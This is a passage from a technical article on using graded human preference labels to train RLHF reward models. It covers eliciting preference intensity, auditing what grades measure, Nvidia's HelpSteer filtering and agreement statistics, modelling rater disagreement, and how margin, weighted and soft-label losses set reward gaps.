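The signal also draws on four raters' labels, whereas the Bradley–Terry model was trained on only one per pair. The extra information about which response is better could explain some of the gain, but two further experiments suggest it doesn't explain all of it. Using the four raters' average opinion as a soft label in Bradley–Terry training lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 0.4 points, and using the agreement score as a soft label raised it by 0.5. Neither change was significant. The ranking loss evidently made better use of the same scores, plausibly because it gives large gaps to pairs with reliable labels and small gaps to disputed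 ones. That would improve a reward model even if the gaps didn't track how much better one response was.

### Asking which preference is stronger

ResponseRank infers an order of intensity from a signal, but a developer can also ask raters for the order. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose showing someone two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. The two pairs can come from different prompts. This resembles the comparisons of differences that Suppes and Winet studied, and Chittepu and colleagues trace it to MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from such judgements.

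Their loss for a reward model uses the weaker preference as a margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(reward gap of the stronger pair − reward gap of the weaker pair)

If the gaps are 1.5 and 1, the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, compared with 0.20 for the stronger pair under Bradley–Terry. Training widens the stronger gap and treats the weaker one as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by pushing the weaker gap below zero and reversing that preference.

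They tested a version of this loss for direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored each response. In one set of experiments, the pair with the larger score difference counted as the stronger preference. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly matched preferences won 62.4% of comparisons against one trained without margins, with another reward model as the judge. A model trained with the score differences themselves as margins won 61.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, their length-corrected win rates were 14.2% and 12.4% respectively.

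The other set used GPT-4.1 to label which of two preferences was stronger, with only 5,000 preferences for training. GPT-4.1 called 7.9% of the matches ties and agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback scores on 75.4% of the rest. The resulting model won 62.2% of comparisons, against 56.9% when the scores served as margins. Its advantage on AlpacaEval (11.1% against 10.4%) was within the margin of error.

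Under random matching, strong preferences are more often the stronger member of a match, so they get more training. This extra weight could in principle explain the improvement, but weighting each pair by its score difference won only 53.7% and 50.7% in the two sets of experiments. Chittepu and colleagues also tried giving every preference the same number of weaker partners. This raised accuracy on held-out pairs from about 71% to 80%, but accuracy was slightly higher still when they replaced the labels with random ones, so the gain came from how they matched the preferences and not from information about intensity. Random matching hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs, but it raised the correlation between the learned gaps and the score differences from 0.29 to 0.36.

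Asking raters to compare two preferences is a more direct way to elicit intensity than using timing or agreement, because raters say which difference is larger. It also avoids some problems with grades. A rater who calls almost everything "much better" can still say which of two differences is greater, and raters have no cutpoints to place differently. Comparing pairs from different prompts can also put preferences about recipes and contracts on a common scale, which grading one pair at a time does not guarantee.

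Raters could still take "stronger" to mean "surer", so this question also needs a "suppose" clause: "Suppose you are right about both pairs. In which one would getting the worse answer matter more?"

No human raters took part in these experiments, so their consistency and speed on this task are unknown. Each question involves two prompts and four responses, which is a lot to read for one binary answer. A developer could spare raters most of that reading by asking them to compare two pairs they have just judged.

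## Testing what a set of grades measures

A developer who already has a set of graded labels can't reword the question, but can still find out how raters used the levels. This requires repeat judgements by the same raters and a measure, independent of the grades, of how much better one response is than the other. The written guidelines aren't enough, because they only show what the developer asked raters to do.

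### What each reading predicts

If grades record confidence, raters should repeat their high-grade choices more often than their low-grade ones. Suppose a rater picks the better response with probability p each time a pair comes up, and the first choice doesn't influence the second. The two choices then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90.5% for p = 0.95 and 50.5% for p = 0.55, just above the 50% expected from random choices.

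If grades record intensity, they should correlate with an independent measure of how large the difference between two responses is, even among pairs on which raters are equally consistent. Consistency must be held equal because people tend to be surer about larger differences, so grades that record confidence will also correlate with size across a whole dataset.

Holding consistency equal is difficult. An auditor might repeat every pair once and keep only those on which the rater made the same choice twice, but the remaining pairs would still include many guesses, because a rater who guesses repeats the same choice half the time. These pairs would often involve small differences, so grades that recorded only confidence would still appear to track the size of the difference.

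Planted pairs avoid this problem. The auditor writes several pairs of each of the four kinds in the earlier example. Raters should choose correctly almost every time on both the recognisable overdose and the typo, so these differ in size but hardly in consistency. The contradictory doses match the recognisable overdose in size, but raters should choose less consistently on them. Raters must notice that the doses conflict, because an error they overlook will get a low grade whatever the grades measure.

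| Average grades compared | If grades mean size | If grades mean confidence | If grades mean expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised overdose and typo | overdose higher | about equal | overdose higher |
| Recognised overdose and contradictory doses | about equal | recognised overdose higher | recognised overdose higher |
| Contradictory doses and typo | doses higher | typo higher | about equal |

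If half the raters graded by size and half by confidence, their average grades would match the last column, but their individual grades would differ. A rater who discounts size when in doubt calls both the typo and the contradictory doses "slightly better". In the mixed group, raters who grade by size call the doses "much better" and the typo "slightly better", and those who grade by confidence do the reverse.

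Prompts with three responses allow another test. In Xing's example, A is the best response and C the worst, but any pair involving A is hard to judge. Grades that measure the size of the preference would be highest for A over C, since that difference is the sum of the other two, while grades that measure confidence would be highest for B over C, the only easy comparison. Careless grading will sometimes break the size pattern too, so the breaks are evidence against it only if they occur consistently more often than carelessness would explain.

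### Measuring size independently

The simplest independent measure is the gap between separate ratings of the two responses. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), participants rated two chatbot responses on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, then chose one or declared a tie. Among those who read the responses as text, the two ratings differed by an average of 42 points when they declared a preference and 3 points when they declared a tie.

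However, one person's ratings are an unreliable standard of comparison. Broukhim and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses rather than from raters or chance. It was 0.24 for a single reader and 0.74 for the average of about nine. An auditor should therefore average several people's ratings and exclude whoever gave the grade being tested, since one misreading could affect both that person's rating and their grade.

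Even averaged ratings fail on the contradictory doses, because people who can't tell which dose is right will score the two answers about the same on average. Willingness to pay has the same weakness. Counting changed words also fails, because one digit can separate a safe dose from a dangerous one. On factual prompts, the measure has to come from an expert who knows which answer is wrong and can judge how serious the error is.

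### Evidence that fits both readings

Many common checks measure only whether someone else, or a reward model, picks the same response as the rater. Doubling the true difference has exactly the same effect on these checks as halving the noise. In the earlier example with a difference of 1 and a noise scale of 1, either change raises agreement between two raters from 73% to 96%. Grades will therefore predict agreement whether they follow the size of the difference or the rater's confidence.

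Meta's 2023 results for Llama 2 are an example. On its own test set, the helpfulness reward model matched raters' choices more often at higher grades:

| Grade | Helpfulness model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% |

Meta attributed the slope to the responses becoming more similar. That explanation works if the levels measure how much better one response is, because small differences are harder to learn and raters judge them less reliably. But if the levels measure confidence, raters pick the worse response more often at the lower levels, and no model can predict those mistakes reliably. Even a model that always picked the better response would match only 55% of the choices made by raters who are right 55% of the time.

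The HelpSteer3 audit in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* is a cleaner test of whether grades carry information, because it never uses a rater's own grade to predict that rater's choice. Khorasani and colleagues held out each rater in turn and kept that rater's judgement only if the pair had at least three raters and all the others preferred the same response. They then averaged the others' grades and checked whether the held-out rater also preferred that response.

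| Average grade from the other raters | Held-out judgements | Held-out rater agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between high and low grades is 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.98 to 4.32. The interval was computed by resampling whole prompts, so that several judgements on one prompt don't count as independent evidence. The three groups and the criteria for success were fixed in advance. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 held-out judgements, gave a similar difference of 4.20 points.

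Requiring the other raters to agree gives the held-out rater a clear direction to match, but it removes much of the disagreement. If three raters split two against one, setting aside either member of the majority leaves a split, so the audit counts only the dissenter's judgement. It excludes any pair that divides four raters evenly. The 100% figures therefore don't mean that raters never disagree about strongly graded pairs. In HelpSteer2, *Diverging Preferences* found that 24% of pairs had raters on opposite sides with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference, based on separate scores.

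Nvidia had also filtered out pairs whose grades lay far apart, which may account for some or all of the rise. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero. If two raters both give a 3, a third who prefers the other response is at least four points away from them, but if they both give a 1, the third may be only two points away. A filter on distance therefore removes disagreement with strong preferences before disagreement with slight ones.

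Khorasani and colleagues say the audit can't distinguish a larger reward gap from a larger gap relative to noise, because nobody observes the true gap or the true noise scale. The audit supports using the grades as evidence about the direction of the reward gap, but a developer who wants to use them to measure its size needs the planted pairs or an expert's severity ratings.

### Repeated judgements

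*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports test-retest figures for graded comparisons. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first graded "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (58.6%).

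Both readings also predict this slope, and the sample is small. A rough 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from −7 to 37 points, even before allowing for several judgements from each person. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", and switching to it counted as a change. "Slightly better" is one step from that option and "much better" is two, so the lower grade could look less repeatable even if raters were equally sure of both.

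In *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024), raters compared five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, always from the same two language models, and picked the same model only 46% of the time. This figure is lower, but it doesn't isolate raters' noise, because each pair contained newly sampled summaries and the better one could come from a different model each time. To measure that noise, an auditor has to repeat the exact text.

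Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched two public datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, 19.9% of these pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 35.7% were inconsistent (240 of 673).

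The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem, because only three of its seven prompt pairs made the same request in different words. The other four differed in ways that should change the rating, such as how graphic the requested description of cruelty was. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM where the prompt, response and model were identical. In one, a person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Since they classified only inconsistent cases, these counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

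Both datasets contain ratings of single items, which can change even when comparisons stay the same. Someone who can't decide whether a plain greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to a rude one. The percentages therefore don't apply to graded comparisons, but the method of looking for repeats does.

The PluriHarms results also give a reason not to simply drop inconsistent raters. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

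Consistent grades also don't show what a rater means by a label. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may do well on repeat tests. Likewise, a rater who always grades by confidence can be as consistent as one who always grades by strength of preference.

If a dataset has no repeats, an auditor can check whether each rater's choices form a consistent order, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The test requires at least three responses per prompt and is lenient, because with three responses a rater who chooses at random fails only a quarter of the time.

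### Scale habits and position effects

Raters place their cutpoints differently, so pooling their grades can hide a real pattern. In this invented example, two raters judge equal numbers of pairs.

| Rater | Pairs graded "much better" | Same choice on repeat, "much better" | Same choice on repeat, other grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Bold | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Both pooled | 50% | 78% | 76% |

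Each rater's grades predict consistency well, but the pooled difference is only 2 points because the bold rater gives most of the "much better" labels. An auditor should therefore calculate the difference within each rater before averaging. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly ranked stated strengths only against others from the same rater. If everyone grades the same planted pairs, the auditor can also see who calls almost everything "much better".

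Evidence on position effects is mixed. Broukhim and colleagues showed raters two responses one after the other and found slightly higher ratings for the second (p = 0.012). *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how raters read the responses, found no bias towards either position (p = 0.593). An auditor can test a group of raters for position bias by repeating some pairs with the two responses swapped. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a procedure an auditor could follow, although its raters judged similarity rather than preference. Each repeat came at least 12 items after the original, with the order reversed, and each rater also saw two pairs of identical responses as an attention check.

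If a rater switches to the other response when the two responses swap positions, they have chosen the same side twice. Random switches should be split about equally between left and right. If raters switch on 60 pairs and choose the right both times on 42 of them, they probably favour the right (p ≈ 0.003). If the pairs were repeated in the same order, this habit would look like consistency. Position might also affect the grade without changing the choice, so the auditor should compare each pair's grades in the two orders.

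### A minimum audit

The following plan assumes a four-level scale and 20 of the original raters.

| Part of the audit | Pairs | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Planted pairs | 20 (five of each kind), all graded by every rater | 400 |
| Repeats with the order swapped | 30 per rater, spread evenly over the four grades | 600 |
| Identical responses | 2 per rater | 40 |
| Severity of plain errors in the existing data | 100, each judged by two experts | 200 |

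The raters' share is 1,040 judgements. These would take about 23 hours at 79 seconds each, the time participants in the study by Broukhim and colleagues took per text comparison.

The repeats give 150 judgements per level, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in consistency from 60% at one level to 75% at another. The planted pairs can show how individual raters use the scale. A rater who grades by size should put the contradictory doses about two levels above the typo. If that rater's grades for similar pairs typically vary by one level, the difference between two averages of five grades has a standard error of about 0.6 levels, so a two-level difference would be easy to detect.

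For the last part, experts pick ordinary pairs in which one response contains an error that any attentive rater would catch. Consistency should then be high across all the pairs, and if grades measure how much better one response is, they should rise with the severity of the error. With 100 pairs, the auditor has a better than 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between grade and severity. These calculations assume that judgements are independent, which they aren't, so the auditor should compute the final intervals by resampling whole raters and expect them to be wider.

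If the original raters are no longer available, new raters can grade the planted pairs under the old instructions. Their grades show how people tend to read the wording, though the original raters may have read it differently. Researchers can still test the original grades directly against the experts' severity ratings, because this requires no new judgements from the original raters.

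## Combining the grades of raters who disagree

On Nvidia's scale, a rater grades a response 1 if it is slightly better than another, 3 if it is much better and −3 if it is much worse. If three raters all give a 1, their average is 1. The average is also 1 if two raters give a 3 and the third gives a −3. A developer who keeps only the average will therefore treat a slight preference that all the raters share the same as a strong disagreement between them.

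### What an average mixes together

Suppose a share p of raters prefer one response, the rest prefer the other, and every grade has size s. The average signed grade is

p × s − (1 − p) × s = (2p − 1) × s

When raters' grades are all the same size, their signed average has the same form as one rater's expected difference, (2c − 1) × s, with the share of raters who agree in place of the confidence c. Full agreement on a grade of 1 gives 1 × 1, and two-thirds agreement on grades of size 3 gives 1/3 × 3, so both averages are 1.

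An average also treats the steps between levels as equal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can reverse the order of estimated effects, and that collecting more data doesn't fix the error.

The best way to combine grades depends on what they measure. Suppose two people without medical training lean towards one of the contradictory doses and a pharmacist is certain of the other, so the grades are 1, 1 and −3. A majority vote picks the dose that the pharmacist rejects. If the grades measure confidence, where 1 means 55% and 3 means 99%, and the raters judge independently, the developer should add their log-odds. This gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 4.6 = −4.2, or a 1.5% chance that the two laypeople are right. If the grades measure intensity, the average of −0.33 is a reasonable summary, provided that a 3 means the same strength of preference to everyone.

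### How Nvidia filters disagreement

Wang and colleagues collected three to five grades for most pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. They then processed the grades in four steps.

1. Keep the three grades that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three span more than 2 points. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Average the three grades and round to the nearest whole number.
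4. Drop the pair if the result is 0. This removed 22% of the remaining pairs.

In their example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 leave −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 points, so the pair goes.

For every pair that survives, the three grades kept all favour the same response. Because the scale has no zero, the only grades on opposite sides that lie within 2 points of each other are −1 and 1. A mixed set of three must therefore be either −1, −1, 1 or −1, 1, 1. These average −0.33 and 0.33, which both round to 0, so step 4 removes them. Grades on the same side are never more than 2 points apart, so the filter never removes a pair because raters disagreed about the level of preference. So the procedure keeps a pair if at least three raters preferred the same response, apart from pairs with fewer than three usable grades and occasional ties over which three grades are closest.

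With five raters, at least three are always on the same side, so every pair passes the test in step 2, however divided the raters are. Grades of 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3 become three 3s, and the released label is "much better". The pairs with extra raters were often the ones that had divided the first three. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes recruiting two more raters when the first three gave helpfulness scores more than 2 points apart. Samples had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about a fifth had five.

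The table compares this procedure with other ways of combining the same grades.

| Method | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, −3 | 3, 3, 3, −3, −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Majority direction | win | win | win |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | slightly better | dropped | much better |
| Every direction kept | 3 wins | 2 wins, 1 loss | 3 wins, 2 losses |

Wang and colleagues drop the zeros because they take a near-zero average to indicate "low-confidence preferences". With three grades, though, a zero can arise only when raters slightly prefer different responses. Each rater may be sure of that slight preference, as people often are about style. Nobody asked the raters how confident they were, so the zero shows only low agreement and small grades.

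Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to a larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They released the zeros but didn't train on them. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* page defines 0 as "about the same", although the raters had no such option. According to the page, each pair also comes with individual grades from up to three raters. If those are the three grades that survived the filter, a dissenting grade can appear only where the other two raters gave a 1. The filter alone would therefore guarantee the 100% agreement that Khorasani and colleagues found for middle and high grades in their HelpSteer3 audit, whatever the grades measured.

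### Why the agreement score rises

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between raters' grades to the average expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw grades, 0.843 after steps 1 and 2, and 0.878 after they removed the zeros.

Nobody judged any pair again between these measurements, so the rise can't reflect better judgement. The filter removes disagreement, and kappa then measures how little remains. Random grades show how strong this effect is. Suppose three raters choose each of the six grades by rolling a die, which gives a kappa of 0. Of the 216 equally likely combinations, 60 span no more than 2 points, and their kappa is 0.83. Six of those round to 0, and the remaining 54 have a kappa of 0.86, almost as high as Nvidia's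 final figure. (If −1 and 1 count as neighbouring levels, the two figures are 0.76 and 0.77.)

The share of pairs that pass the filter is more informative. About 70% of the real pairs passed, compared with 25% of the random ones, so the real raters agreed far more than they would have by chance, even though extra raters helped some pairs pass.

Agreement on the earlier helpfulness scores rose for several reasons. Kappa went from 0.465 to 0.706 while Nvidia and its vendor clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases and removed raters who often disagreed with others. The clarifications may well have improved the judgements. A final filter raised kappa to 0.791, and by then about half of all annotations had been removed. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of subjectivity as well as misunderstanding, and say they set the filter's threshold with this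 in mind.

### How often raters disagree, and why

*Diverging Preferences* examines the individual labels that datasets usually discard. It counts a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless they all reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The HelpSteer2 figures use separate scores from the unfiltered data, not the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference.

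The researchers then read disputed pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages overlap.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
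| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. A rater who wants advice and a rater who wants a quick answer could each be sure of their choice. If two raters grade this pair 3 and two grade it −3, the average is 0, a grade that none of them gave. A split group may be made up of confident people with different tastes, and discarding its labels as uncertain would remove the evidence that tastes differ.

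The coding makes this explanation plausible for many pairs, but it can't establish the cause of any particular disagreement. The researchers coded only disputed pairs, and agreed pairs may differ in length and format just as often. When three of them coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check their categories, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Frequent disagreement isn't decisive either, because four raters who each choose the better response 90% of the time would disagree on 34% of pairs through mistakes alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, similarly acknowledges that a two-to-one split among three raters could mean that one of them misread the post.

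Asking the same raters again helps to separate taste from noise. If everyone had the same tastes and made mistakes equally often, two raters would match each other as often as one rater matched their own earlier choice. Suppose ten raters split five to five and each would repeat their choice 95% of the time. A random pair of raters matches less than half the time, so some raters must have stable differences in taste. If each rater would repeat their choice only half the time, the split would not be evidence of differing tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated even their "much better" choices only 73.9% of the time, so some disagreement between raters is probably noise.

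Discussion can also reveal mistakes. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) recounts that OpenAI's researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest. After they discussed them, agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests they had overlooked things the first time, although some may have given way to colleagues.

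Raters can also prefer different responses while accepting both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three responses to locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. They illustrate how two answers can both be valid with the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be given as 1957, for the Federation of Malaya, or 1963, for the formation of Malaysia. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so choosing a single winner discarded at least one response that most raters found acceptable.

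That percentage doesn't show that the participants had distinct points of view, because they accepted 65% of all responses. If each decision had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response accepted by a majority. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their points of view differed.

### Agreement as a sign of a quality gap

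An older interpretation, from Gooding and Mansoor, is that agreement mostly reflects how much better one response is. In OpenAI's summary data, 22 raters split evenly on one pair, while the vote on another was unanimous. Gooding and Mansoor attribute such contrasts largely to the difference in quality between the summaries. They also argue that a reward model trained only on easy, unanimous comparisons may learn superficial cues.

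To test this, they trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a set covering the full range, and a random sample. The full-range set gave the most accurate model on held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set gave the least accurate. But the best model from the high-agreement set correlated more strongly with experts' ratings of factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the full-range set. For relevance, the full-range set did better, at 0.74 against 0.51.

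The results support including some contested pairs, but they don't show that agreement measures how much two summaries differ. A low-agreement set would train a poor model whether its summaries were equally good or its raters had opposite tastes, because the labels would conflict in either case.

### Reward gaps on disputed pairs

*Diverging Preferences* found that reward models give disputed and agreed pairs much the same reward gaps. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on either one aggregated label per pair or every rater's label. For each held-out MultiPref pair, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher, so a probability near 0.5 corresponds to a reward gap near zero.

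| Held-out pairs | Trained on aggregated labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

Training on every label only made the model less decisive about all kinds of pairs. For models trained on aggregated labels, using a small gap between two responses' rewards to predict strong disagreement among raters was slightly worse than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. A model that also predicted a variance did better, at 0.615 and 0.582.

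Diverging and agreed pairs can also differ in how strong the preferences are. A diverging pair has at least one significant preference by definition, whereas the raters of an agreed pair can all prefer one response only slightly, for example because the other has a typo. A modest reward gap may be right for pairs like that.

### Keeping every label

Once a developer has collected all the labels, keeping them takes almost no extra work. For grades of 3, 3 and −3, the soft label is 2/3, and for three 1s it is 1, so training can at least distinguish disagreement from agreement. Fang and colleagues built soft labels this way from four public datasets. The soft label still discards the size of each grade, so a developer who wants to model intensity has to keep the full set of grades.

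Training on every rater's label has not been shown to improve accuracy. In *Diverging Preferences*, it predicted individual raters' choices slightly less well than training on aggregated labels, with 64.8% against 66.3% on MultiPref and 67.8% against 68.3% on HelpSteer2. The better reason to keep the individual labels is that every other remedy requires them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls on developers to release them, and compares this to courts that rule by majority but record the dissenting opinions. The release should also include grades removed by filters and an anonymous identifier for each rater. The sample records on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 page contain each rater's grade and reason but no identifier, so records like these can't show how a particular rater uses the scale.

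### Modelling individual raters

With identifiers, a developer can estimate each rater's habits together with the differences between responses. One suitable model comes from educational testing, where examiners mark the same essays more or less severely:

P(rater r gives pair i a grade of k or higher) = σ( a_r × (d_i − b_rk) )

Here d_i is the lead of one response over the other, b_rk is the rater's cutpoint for grade k, and a_r is the rater's reliability, the inverse of their noise scale. Suppose the lead is 2 and two raters both have a reliability of 2. The rater whose cutpoint for "much better" is 1 uses that grade 88% of the time, while the rater whose cutpoint is 3 uses it 12% of the time. Reliability also affects how often a rater picks the better response. With the same lead and a cutpoint of 0 between the two responses, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks the better one 98% of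 the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. The fitted model therefore gives the noisier rater's labels less weight.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses this formula for AI judges whose prompts vary in wording. The unit is still arbitrary, as it is for ungraded choices. But if each rater's cutpoints stay fixed across prompts, all leads share that unit, so the developer can compare a lead on a recipe with a lead on a contract.

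Simpler versions of the model leave out some of these habits. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a reliability for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model, which suits labels without grades. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that some models of severity and response style assume that all raters are equally consistent. *VetScore* (2026) provides some evidence that individual cutpoints matter. Its annotators scored the potential harm of veterinary claims with substantially different cutpoints, but the fitted model suggested that each annotator used the scale consistently.

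Estimating these habits takes a lot of data. A six-level scale has five cutpoints, so each rater adds six unknowns. MultiPref's 189 raters judged about 225 pairs each, which may be enough. HelpSteer3-Preference had over 6,400 raters for 40,476 pairs, or about 19 retained grades each. With so few grades per rater, the developer would have to pull each rater's estimates towards the average or fit one set of cutpoints to a whole group. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits one set for people and another for AI judges.

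Nvidia's vendors might also need separate cutpoints. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that grades from Scale AI's raters clustered around −2 and 2, while grades from Translated's raters clustered around 0. They suggest that the vendors may have trained people to give stronger or more hedged judgements, but the two groups also worked on different prompts, which could explain the difference too. If both groups graded some of the same pairs, the developer could tell these explanations apart.

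A model with a single lead per pair assumes that all raters are trying to judge the same thing. Suppose seven raters always prefer detailed answers and three always prefer short ones. The model will give the three a low reliability and discount their labels as if they were careless, even though they never contradict themselves. A developer should check reliability against repeated judgements before treating it as a measure of care.

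### Splitting raters by group

A developer can fit a separate reward model to each identifiable group of raters, or give one model the rater's group as an input, but this works only if the groups have different preferences. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the choices of the two experts and two crowdworkers who judged each MultiPref pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

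Noise alone could produce a figure like that, even if the groups didn't differ. Ignoring ties, if all four raters chose the better response 82% of the time, about 9% of such pairs would still have opposite winners. Dividing the same raters at random many times can show whether the real groups disagree more than random ones. If they don't, splitting the data only leaves each model with fewer labels.

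### When a majority label is enough

A majority label works well when one response really is better, raters make independent mistakes, and each is right more often than not. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a response states the wrong dose so confidently that each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Adding more raters of the same kind would make this worse, so the developer needs an expert.

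On matters of taste, a majority label is adequate if the aim is to please most people with a single answer and the minority loses little. The minority loses little when the grades are 1, 1 and −1, but perhaps not when they are 1, 1 and −3.

Majority labels can also be enough for comparing a few models overall, because many disagreements cancel out. Jha found that expert and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. This was partly luck, since the order changed in 28% of resampled datasets. Jha estimates that with ten models, at least one would change place 86% of the time. The cancelling helps a reward model less, because it trains on each pair's label and not on the overall ranking.

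## Choosing a training loss for graded labels

To train on each rater's grade, a developer has to turn it into a number. The developer can subtract the number from the reward gap, multiply the loss by it, or use it as the target probability. Each choice gives the grade a different meaning and produces a different reward gap in the trained model.

### Where each loss settles

Suppose many raters compare A with B and 75% prefer A. Let g be the reward gap, A's score minus B's. The plain Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(g) for each rater who chose A and −log σ(−g) for each rater who chose B. The total loss is lowest when g equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is log(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10. If every rater chooses A, the loss keeps falling as g increases, so the gap grows for as long as training continues.

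A margin m changes the loss to

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

with a larger m for a higher grade. If every rater has a margin of 1, each of A's supporters pulls with strength σ(1 − g) and each of B's with strength σ(1 + g). The pulls balance at a gap of 1.78. With a margin of 3 they balance at 3.70. The margin therefore works as a distance added to the separation that the choices would produce anyway, although it has no effect when raters split evenly.

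Wang and colleagues introduced a weighted loss, which multiplies the plain loss by the grade:

loss = −w × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of the comparison. If all raters use the same grade, the weights cancel and the gap stays at 1.10. But if A's supporters say "much better" (weight 3) and B's say "slightly better" (weight 1), the gap becomes log((0.75 × 3) / (0.25 × 1)) = log 9 = 2.20.

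With a soft label p, the loss is

loss = −p × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − p) × log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

A single grade then has a definite target gap, the log-odds of p. Labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 give targets of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the model's gap exceeds the target, training reduces it, even when all raters agree. Afsharrad and colleagues trace this use of grades to Apple's 2024 language models. Apple's next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a preference loss regularised by grades of single responses.

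The table compares the losses in four cases. Margins and weights are 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95.

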